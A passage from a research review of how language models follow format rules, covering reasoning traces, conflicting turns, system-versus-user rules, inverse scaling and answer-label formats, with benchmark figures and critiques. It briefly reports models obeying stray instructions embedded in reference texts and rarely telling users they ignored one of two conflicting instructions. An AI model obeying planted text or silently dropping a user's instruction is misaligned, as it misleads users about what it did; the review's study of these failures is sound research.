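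Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost the most on IFEval, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models with built-in reasoning lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a trace. The large losses came from asking ordinary chat models to reason, and may not generalize to models trained to do so.

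Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result and found four patterns:

- Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON or quotation marks around the whole answer.
- It helped with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times.
- It hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit.
- It hurt when the model added something helpful that broke the rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be in another language.

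These patterns describe what happened but don't predict it well. In one example where reasoning helped, Claude repeated the user's request word for word, as the rule required, only when it reasoned first. But failing to repeat the request is also one of the typical ways reasoning does harm.

To explain the harm, the researchers measured how much attention the model pays to the rule as it writes the answer:

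$$\beta = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|} \sum_{t \in A} \sum_{j \in C} a_{t,j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of answer tokens, $C$ is the set of prompt tokens that state the rules, and $a_{t,j}$ is the attention from answer token $t$ to rule token $j$, averaged over the heads in a layer. Reasoning usually lowered $\beta$. Some drop is inevitable, because the attention weights at each step add up to 1 and a trace adds more tokens to share them. If attention were spread evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.005, and a 600-token trace would cut that to 0.00125. Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where attention to the rule fell further when reasoning did harm than when it helped, though this is only a correlation in one small model.

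The researchers recommend training a classifier to decide when a model should reason. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, but the model scored 75.2% when it never reasoned. Never reasoning beat the classifier for 10 of the 13 models in their IFEval results, so leaving reasoning off would usually have been better for simple rules. Having the model review its answer worked better in some cases. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning.

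### Rules added to mathematics problems

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics, the kind of task they are trained for. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, each with one to three rules drawn from a set of 15 that a program can check. Of the 23 models tested, Qwen3-14B did best, following every rule in 50.7% of its responses. Its rate was 71.1% on school problems but only 20.0% on AIME competition problems. The drop may not be entirely a failure to follow rules, because hard problems lead to long traces and a limit of 16,384 tokens may have cut some outputs off before the answer.

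Fu and colleagues also trained models to reason and then measured their compliance. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics score is the average of five separate tests without added rules.

| Training | Followed every rule | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Worked examples with long traces | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
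| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small bonus for using the markers | 14.5% | 24.8% |

All four kinds of training improved performance in mathematics and reduced compliance. The bonus for using the markers seemed to prevent most of the loss in compliance here, but it made almost no difference for the model's mathematics-specialised version. Compliance was low from the start, so these results are weaker evidence about models that already follow instructions well. Scores from published models suggest that such models can also lose a lot of compliance. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 90.4% on IFEval, and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 78.7%.

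The researchers suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the rule and the answer. They tested this by repeating the rule at the end of the trace. The share of Qwen3-32B's responses that followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The result fits their explanation, although repeating a rule also emphasizes it. Repeating it in the original prompt, before the trace, would separate the effect of emphasis from that of distance.

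Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning traces themselves reduce compliance. Fu and colleagues found lower compliance with longer traces, but harder problems also produce longer traces. When they forced a small model to keep reasoning on the same school problems, compliance still declined. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between trace length and compliance on their benchmarks.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

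Senthil Kumar switched reasoning on and off in the same models, so differences in training can't explain the results. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Of four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points and one didn't change.

These averages are small, but between 10% and 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse in each Qwen3 model. Reasoning helped with rules that involve counting or organising the whole answer, such as a word count. It hurt with rules that a single slip can break, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so a difference between the groups was likely. But the same pattern appeared in all four Hunyuan models, where reasoning added 11 to 20 points on the first group and subtracted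 5 to 10 on the second.

Reasoning lowered Qwen3's compliance with the exact rules by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length. Much of the drop therefore comes from longer answers, which offer more chances to break a rule. A tag ban resembles these rules, since a single tag breaks it. However, reasoning had no consistent effect on compliance with IFEval's ban on listed words, so it is hard to predict whether it would help or hurt compliance with a tag ban.

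Part of the harm seems to begin before the model starts writing the trace. Senthil Kumar took cases in which the model passed in one mode and failed in the other, and copied activations from the passing mode into the failing one while the model read the prompt. On average, copying a single component repaired 32% to 58% of the failures on exact rules, depending on model size, and 14% to 40% of those on counting rules. So for exact rules, switching modes may itself change how the model processes the prompt, while the benefit for counting rules depends more on what the model writes in the trace.

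Reasoning has similarly uneven effects on newer models in a related kind of task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on some of the tests and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B's on the easier ones. The tests did not measure whether the models obeyed a format rule.

### Teaching the model to check its draft

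Yakovleva and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to write a draft in its trace, review it against each rule and revise it if the review found a violation. They used the editing method again, and the editor also corrected faulty reviews. Training covered three of IFEval's rule types, including bans on listed words.

The model followed a single rule of a kind it had practised 96% of the time, up from 85%, and the margin of error on that gain was 8 points. It followed other kinds of rule 91% of the time, down from 93%, a difference that could be chance. So the model didn't learn a general skill of checking its work.

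In the traces, the model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that violated a rule, and its revisions fixed the problem 62% of the time. It therefore repaired about one faulty draft in nine. Most of the others went unrepaired because the model approved them, although a short program would have rejected them.

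## Instructions that conflict with the rest of the conversation

In most of the tests so far, nothing else in the prompt contradicted the rule. In a longer conversation, the assistant's earlier replies may have ignored the rule, or another instruction may contradict it. A model that then breaks the rule may have lost track of it or given priority to something else.

### Asked for "USA", shown "EU"

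In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations in which the assistant seems to have disobeyed from the start. In one, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The researchers supply the assistant's reply, "EU". The user then asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the pre-written reply is "EU" again. After $N$ such turns, the user asks one more question, such as the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes its own reply. It can follow the instruction by answering "USA" or continue the pattern by answering "EU".

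$N$ took twelve values between 1 and 50, with 35 sets of questions at each value. The 13 models, nine of them open-weight, always output their most probable token. Four other conditions also used fixed replies, such as "The earth is round" against "The earth is flat". In eight more, the instruction was to answer in a particular way, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies translated into French. The table shows average compliance over all twelve values of $N$, and the first value at which compliance was 50% or lower.

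| Model | Fixed reply | Half or less at | Varied reply | Half or less at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 turns |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
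| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The averages depend on which lengths the researchers chose. A model that always obeyed after one contrary turn and never after more than one would score 8%. Qwen3 235B scored 1.2%, so it obeyed at most about one time in seven even after a single "EU".

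Adding turns also moves the instruction further from the final question, so a long conversation tests whether the model remembers the instruction as well as whether it resists the pattern. Distance can't explain why the four models were already at or below 50% after one turn. It may contribute to the later declines, and putting a long neutral text before a single contrary reply would show how much.

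With fixed replies, compliance had no significant correlation with scores on IFBench or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions ($p > 0.28$ for both). With varied replies, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55 ($p = 0.052$). Camassa and Shiller conclude that resistance with fixed replies is unrelated to general intelligence, but with 13 models only a correlation of about 0.55 or more would count as significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link.

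### The Llama exception

Llama 3.3 still gave the requested fixed reply 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns, while Llama 3.1, which is the same size, had fallen to 49%. Camassa and Shiller do not establish the cause, but they suggest that Meta may have emphasised obedience to system prompts in training, or that the chat template or training data may be responsible. However, the system prompt in these conversations only described a helpful assistant, and the instruction was in the user's message.

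The difference probably comes from post-training. Nous Research built Hermes 4 70B on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, but Hermes scored 2%, while Meta's tuned version scored 89%. Compliance also changed during post-training in OLMo 3.1, which the researchers could test after each stage. With fixed replies, it averaged 4% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO, and RLVR added nothing. The change was clearest after a single contrary turn, where DPO raised compliance from 43% to 85%.

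### Variety in the replies

Most models resisted the pattern better when the replies varied. With varied replies, the model has to deal with the question, and the earlier replies aren't identical. Camassa and Shiller tried to separate the effects of these two differences with two follow-up tests on three models.

In the classification test, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", although every earlier reply was "economics". In the random-facts test, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about animals after earlier replies about geography. The two topics were sometimes swapped.

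| Condition | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Asked for geography, shown animals | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Asked for animals, shown geography | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the eight varied conditions | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question helped little and varied replies helped a lot. Llama showed the opposite pattern. The researchers set it aside as too close to the ceiling to show a difference, but 51% and 73% are well below the ceiling. The evidence for variety therefore comes from two models. Random facts are also longer and more natural than a repeated label, so variety may not be what helped. Single-word replies that change every time, such as a different animal when the user asked for countries, would test variety alone.

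Camassa and Shiller suggest that identical short replies strongly activate attention heads that copy repeated text, but they didn't look inside the models. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did so for a related choice. Its prompts defined endings for made-up words and gave examples, and the model could either apply the definitions or copy the ending of the nearest example. About a third of the 17 models tended to copy. In those models, blocking attention to the example's ending affected the choice more than blocking attention to the word that specified the right answer. In models that applied the definitions, blocking attention to that word had the larger effect. So copying does compete with following a rule inside language models, though choosing endings for made-up words is very different from following a user's request in a chat.

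### What the instruction asked for

The average for Claude Opus 4.6 combines two very different rates. It followed the instruction 87% of the time when the user asked for a true or friendly reply ("The earth is round", "I love being helpful") that went against the pattern in the conversation, but only 6% of the time when the user asked for a false or unfriendly one. The gap averaged 12 points across all models and was close to zero for several.

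In the 6% cases, the pattern and the model's training favour the same reply, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Asking Opus to say "I hate being helpful" with no earlier turns would give the base rate. If it refuses even then, the contrary turns contribute little to the refusals.

### Reasoning about the conflict

Reasoning helped both models that the researchers tested with it. Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68% with fixed replies and from 4% to 60% with varied ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% with varied replies.

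For GPT-5.2 with fixed replies, the paper gives two sets of figures. Its main results list the version without reasoning at 10%, while its comparison with reasoning lists the same version at 17%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its other numbers do. GPT-5.2 scored 10% on "USA" against "EU", and its average for the two true or friendly replies, $a$, was 22 points above its average for the two false or unfriendly ones, $m$. An average of 10% over all five conditions then requires

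$$\frac{10 + 2a + 2m}{5} = 10, \qquad a - m = 22,$$

which gives $a = 21$ and $m = -1$, or zero after rounding. Leaving out the false and unfriendly replies gives $(10 + 2 \times 21)/3 \approx 17$. The comparison with reasoning almost certainly omits those two conditions. On the remaining three, reasoning raised GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%. A separate table on temperature, which seems to include all five, gives 53% with reasoning, to compare with the 10%. The gain is large either way, but comparing 10% with 64% would overstate it.

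Camassa and Shiller print three of Hermes's traces from failed attempts, each showing a different failure. In the translation task, after 43 French replies, the trace contains a mention of the user's request for Russian, goes back and forth, and ends with the conclusion that the request was probably a mistake and the examples show what the user wants. In another trace, from a task where the model was supposed to write "I hate being helpful", the earlier friendly replies are attributed to programming that avoids negative statements, and the model then writes another friendly reply.

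In the remaining trace, from the "USA" task, the model reaches the right decision, "From now on, every answer should be 'USA'", but then prints "EU". Neither misunderstanding nor a changed reading of the request explains that reply. Senthil Kumar inferred a similar gap between trace and answer from ranking scores, but here it is visible in the text. The paper doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurs, so the three examples can't show which is typical.

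### Can models predict what they will do?

In another version of the fixed-reply test, the researchers asked the model, just before the last question, whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average, but always predicting the pattern would have been right 73.2% of the time, because models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

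The models came close to making that guess. In 14.3% of trials, they predicted that they would follow the instruction, about half as often as they actually followed it. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in only 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%, so only 20.6% of its predictions were right.

GPT-5.2 is stranger. It predicted obedience in 22.2% of trials, obeyed in 33.3%, and was right in 44.6%. If every prediction and reply was clearly one or the other, the share of trials $x$ in which it both predicted obedience and obeyed must satisfy

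$$0.446 = x + (1 - 0.222 - 0.333 + x),$$

so $x$ is almost zero. Practically every time GPT-5.2 predicted that it would follow the instruction, it followed the pattern. The paper doesn't discuss this reversal.

Asking models for a prediction also changed their compliance, which rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The question includes both replies and draws attention to the conflict, and a prediction of "EU" adds more text that favours "EU". The predictions therefore do not reliably show what a model would have done if nobody had asked.

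### Is following the pattern a failure?

In these conversations, the user's instruction to answer "USA" applied to every question, and the user never withdrew it. The assistant answered "EU" up to 50 times, and each time the user moved on to the next question without complaint. A reader might conclude that the agreement had changed, but an assistant's repeated mistakes don't normally cancel an instruction, even if the user doesn't object.

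Later context can legitimately change what an instruction means. If someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, the listener may reasonably wonder whether the speaker still wants tea. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) give this example in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, and they tested something similar in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 word pairs. When told to interpret "letter" as "mouse", the model tended to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse after the instruction switched its preference back to "mouse", although such a sentence had little effect without the instruction. The model seems to combine an instruction with later evidence about how words are being used, which is often sensible but here undid the user's explicit request.

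Camassa and Shiller's hint variant tests more directly whether a model treats the "EU" replies as a new agreement. The user explains at the start that the coming replies are pre-written, that this will stop at some point, and that the model should then take care to give the requested answer. With this explanation, the model no longer has a reason to take the "EU" replies as a new agreement. The test used "USA" against "EU" with random sampling and 15 trials at each length.

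| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

(GPT-5.2's 73% is so far above the 10% in the main results that this was probably the version with reasoning.)

The hint helped five of the six models, which suggests that some of their failures came from misreading the situation. But the hint also repeats the instruction, so part of the gain may come from emphasis. Gemini hardly improved, so a changed agreement is a poor explanation for its failures.

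Llama's 48-point drop is the oddest result. It is too large to be the small-sample noise the researchers attribute it to, even if the average rested on only 15 replies. The hint may have confused Llama, which didn't need it. The hint states that "EU" replies are coming but doesn't specify when they will end, so Llama may have continued the pattern as if the pre-written part were still running. Testing Llama with a hint that marks the exact end of the pre-written part would show whether this is right.

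### One rule from the system, another from the user

An explicit rule can conflict with another rule as well as with examples. When two rules conflict, a low compliance rate can mean that the model followed the wrong rule or that it followed neither. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes these cases.

The experiment used 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible rules, most of them adapted from IFEval. In one pair, the first rule requires at least ten sentences and the second requires fewer than five. In another, the first requires only English and the second only French. Each prompt had one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. Using both arrangements of each pair with every task gave 1,200 prompts. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, its models should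 follow the system message when the two conflict.

When a prompt contained only one of the rules, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, average compliance with the system's rule ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Geng and colleagues also report, for three models, the system rule's share of the replies that satisfied exactly one rule:

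$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of all replies that followed only the system's rule and only the user's. Dividing $R_1$ by this ratio gives $R_1 + R_2$, and whatever is left followed neither. The table applies this to the short version of the prompts.

| Model | Fails a rule given alone | Follows the system's rule | Follows the user's rule | Follows neither |
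|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 43% | 47% | 10% |

When the two rules conflicted, Claude and GPT-4o-mini followed neither about as often as they failed a rule given alone, or slightly less often. Nearly all of their extra failures on the system's rule therefore came from following the user's rule instead. Qwen also mostly followed the user's rule, but the conflict doubled its rate of following neither. Some of those replies may be attempts to follow both rules, because a French text with an English translation counts as following neither.

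Some replies counted as following a rule did not involve a choice. In one pair, one rule requires the words "awesome" and "need" and the other forbids them, so a model that forgot both rules might still satisfy the ban. All six models leaned towards lower case, more sentences and leaving the keywords out, whichever message contained the rule. Replies to the same tasks without any rules would show how much of this is default behaviour.

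Models also rarely mentioned the contradiction, with rates ranging from 0.1% of replies for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of its replies. Almost none of those followed the user's rule, and about half followed neither rule.

Llama 3.1 70B followed the system prompt's rule only 16.4% of the time on average, so special training on system prompts is unlikely to explain its strong results in Camassa and Shiller's test. The two results are compatible because the instruction in that test came from the user and no other message contradicted it.

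### The sender or the order?

Geng and colleagues always put the system's rule first, so a model that simply prefers the latest instruction would look as if it preferred the user. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested these two preferences separately in 14 open-weight models. In a typical scenario, one message asks for field names in one style, such as camelCase, and another asks for a different style. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared and who seemed to send it.

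The order of the two lines affected which one the models followed, but the direction of the effect depended on whether the lines were in the same message. When they were, the models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The second line may look more like a correction when it comes in its own message.

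When a system rule came first and conflicted with later messages, Qwen3 models followed it in 6% to 17% of cases, Qwen3.5 models in 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the system's instructions above the user's, which suggests that training can establish such a ranking, though the families differ in other ways too. Qwen3 models followed the system rule more often when it was moved to the end, by 20 to 48 percentage points, so part of their apparent disregard for the system message is a tendency to follow whichever instruction came last.

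These percentages exclude replies that followed no instruction, which again matters for distinguishing between choosing the wrong instruction and following none. gpt-oss-120b followed the system's rule in 51% of all usable replies, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 35%. The researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict, so a user would seldom learn that the model had not followed the other.

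If tags behave like field names, the same ban on `<answer>` should have different effects in different models. If a system message requires the tag and a later user message forbids it, Qwen3 would usually obey the ban, while gpt-oss would more often print the tag, as its developer intended for such conflicts. Even when no other instruction contradicts the ban, a model could keep breaking it after the first slip. The tagged answer becomes an example for the next one, and some models in Camassa and Shiller's test stopped following their instructions after a single example. The test probably exaggerates this risk because it used fixed replies, whereas the content between the tags would change from answer to answer. Removing the stray tag from the conversation history before the next question would avoid the problem.

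## Model size: when larger models do better or worse

Larger models usually follow instructions better than smaller ones. Some of the best-known exceptions are tasks in which a short, odd instruction conflicts with something the model learned in training.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. "Larger" here means trained with more computation, through more parameters or more data. The organizers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. Most of the models they tested were base models. In three of the winning tasks, the instruction conflicts with a familiar pattern.

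| Task | Example | Follows the instruction | Follows the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Write a quote ending in "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | π now means 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End this alternating series unexpectedly: A, B, A, B, A | A | B |

The models didn't write their own answers. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two options, so random guessing would score 50%. Suppose a large model gives "fonder" a probability of 0.60 and "heavy" 0.01. The share for "heavy" is

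$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.60} \approx 1.6\%,$$

and the model fails. A tiny model that hardly knows the saying might give "fonder" 0.001 and "heavy" 0.002. The share for "heavy" is then 67%, and the model passes, perhaps without having used the instruction at all. A fall in accuracy with size can therefore mean that larger models know the saying better, even if they understand the instruction just as well or better.

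On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Nearly all models did very badly on the pattern task, and the smallest did slightly better than most larger ones, possibly because they were worse at detecting the pattern.

Instruction tuning didn't reliably help. In another winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake. On this task, accuracy fell more sharply as model size increased in two families of instruction-tuned models than in the base models.

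### A decline that sometimes reverses

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest had 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest had. They also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, with or without the reasoning written out. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
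|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap, one example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Memo Trap, one example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine, one example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Redefine, one example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Pattern task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pattern task, one example | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
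| Pattern task, one example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |

Without examples, accuracy on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose again as models grew, forming a U-shaped curve. Accuracy still declined on four tasks, including Redefine and the pattern task, and improved throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, such as finishing the famous saying. In their explanation, which they did not test, small models can do neither task, medium models do the distractor, and very large models can ignore it and do the intended task.

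PaLM's performance on Memo Trap followed a U-shape as model size increased, but the largest model still scored 14 points below the smallest. Most of the initial decline happened between the 1B and 8B models, which differ in amount of training data as well as size. The 1B model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the 8B model had far more opportunity to learn the sayings.

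The benefit of a single example also depends on which example is used. Wei and colleagues conclude that one example was enough to end the decline on all four remaining tasks. In those runs, each question came with a different, randomly chosen example. When they used the same example for every question, the largest model scored 0.2% on the pattern task instead of 24.4%.

Later models generally did well when they reasoned before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks, with different amounts of reasoning. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the reasoning got longer. Memo Trap was a partial exception, because Claude's accuracy dropped when it began to reason at length. The experiment varied the length of the reasoning, so it can't show how model size affects accuracy on these tasks.

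### A stronger habit and a stronger hold on the rule

A larger model tends to learn common continuations more thoroughly, which makes a ban on one of them harder to follow. But it is also better at using what the prompt contains, including the ban, so increasing size can make a model either better or worse at following it.

There is evidence that larger models can do better or worse. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured how often models give a memorised fact when the prompt contradicts it. Larger Qwen3 base models tended to do this more often (average correlation with size 0.85). In Pythia, a family of models built for research, larger models tended to do it less often for one type of fact (correlation −0.56).

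*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on prompts containing examples with reversed labels, as if someone had marked every positive review as negative. Large models could learn the reversal and apply it to new cases, but small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small models did not learn the reversal. Their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of reviews, which is close to chance. The study also emphasises a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

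A simple model shows how the two effects can combine. It links the base rate $b$ to the violation rate $v$ through $s$, the strength of the ban:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} - s$$

The numbers below are made up.

| | Base rate $b$ | Strength of the ban $s$ | Violation rate $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | 1 | 60% |
| Larger, stronger habit only | 95% | 1 | 87% |
| Larger, better use of the ban only | 80% | 4 | 7% |
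| Larger, both | 95% | 4 | 26% |

Larger models break the ban more often if only their habit of writing the tag strengthens with size, and much less often if only their ability to apply the ban improves. When both grow, the outcome depends on which grows faster, so a falling violation rate doesn't show that the habit has weakened.

A model has no habit of writing an unfamiliar tag, but a ban that names the tag could still make the model more likely to write it. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much a word's score rises when it has just appeared in the prompt. They preceded questions such as "The capital of Germany is" with a single irrelevant word, such as "Calculator", in one condition and with a false claim that the capital is Munich in another.

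As Cerebras-GPT models grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost to an irrelevant word rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, while the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30. Pythia models showed the same trends. Larger models were therefore more likely to repeat an arbitrary word but less likely to accept a false statement. That resistance is usually useful, but it may also hurt larger models on Redefine, where the user wants them to accept that π is 462.

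For an unfamiliar tag, the increase in copying is probably harmless. A boost of 1.97 logits multiplies a word's odds by about 7, which matters little for a tag the model almost never prints. The result also comes from base models and prompts without a ban, so it may not carry over to tuned models.

### Tuned models of different sizes

*Nevermind* (Kim, 2024) tested whether models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would obey a simple ban on a word. The models were given a long text that included advice to eat a sandwich in a San Francisco park. The prompt then told them never to output the word "sandwich" and asked for the best thing to do in the city. Most models with fewer than 70 billion parameters used the word anyway. GPT-4 did best, followed by the 120-billion-parameter model. This suggests that larger models' greater ability to follow the ban outweighs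 any stronger tendency to use the word, but the models came from many developers, who trained them in different ways.

Farajidizaji and Raina's experiment avoids much of that problem because it used only Qwen3.5 models. The steep improvement on reading questions also appeared on two sets of science questions. When the instruction asked for a wrong option, the failure rate fell from 79.8% to 0.5% on one set and from 70.6% to 1.4% on the other as size rose from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The larger models followed this unusual instruction more often even though they were also better at finding the right option, so any pull towards it should have been at least as strong.

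Larger models didn't always do better. Farajidizaji and Raina found that on one arithmetic set, the 27-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 9-billion-parameter model to return the original answer when told to double it. Models between 4 and 9 billion parameters were the most sensitive to the exact wording of the instruction, so a test with only one wording could mislead researchers about the size at which improvement begins.

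Responding more strongly to instructions can also cause mistakes. In *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), models had to ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. With reasoning off, larger Qwen3 models were worse at this than smaller ones. A larger model may be more likely to obey a tag ban, including one that merely appears in a document it has to summarise.

### When only the answer labels change

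Lim and Lim (2026) tested an even simpler kind of instruction in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*. They gave multiple-choice questions to 20 tuned open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and in each prompt they told the model to respond with only the label. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the label of the right option.

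On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. These scores depend on both knowing the answer and using the right format. Lim and Lim measured format compliance separately on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were an allowed label, whether or not it was correct.

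| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.0 | 98.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.1 | 100.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.6 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.2 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.8 | 99.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.2 | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 | 99.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.2 | 100.0 | 10.6 |
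| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2 | 99.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 24.8 | 99.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 58.1 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.0 | 97.1 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.0 | 87.8 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5 improved greatly between 3 and 7 billion parameters, then became less reliable with Roman numerals at the largest size. Overall, the larger models were much more consistent across label types. The 72B model's accuracy on MMLU varied by 7.8 points between label types, compared with 37 to 56 points for the three smallest Qwen models. Lim and Lim nevertheless suggest, based on the 7.8-point variation, that scale may make models more sensitive to the choice of labels.

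The poor results with letters are surprising because multiple-choice questions usually have lettered options, so rarity in training can't be the whole explanation. Many models answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter. If numbers also counted as valid, Qwen2.5 0.5B's score would rise from 6.0% to 91.9%, but Phi-3's would stay close to zero. Phi-3 may have added punctuation or the text of the option, which the exact-match check would reject.

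Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not significantly improve the average result across the 20 models, but some models improved a lot. With examples, Llama 3.1 70B used valid Roman numerals 83.2% of the time, up from 10.6%, while Qwen2.5 0.5B stayed below 1%. The Llama model's failures without examples were therefore not due to an inability to produce the format.

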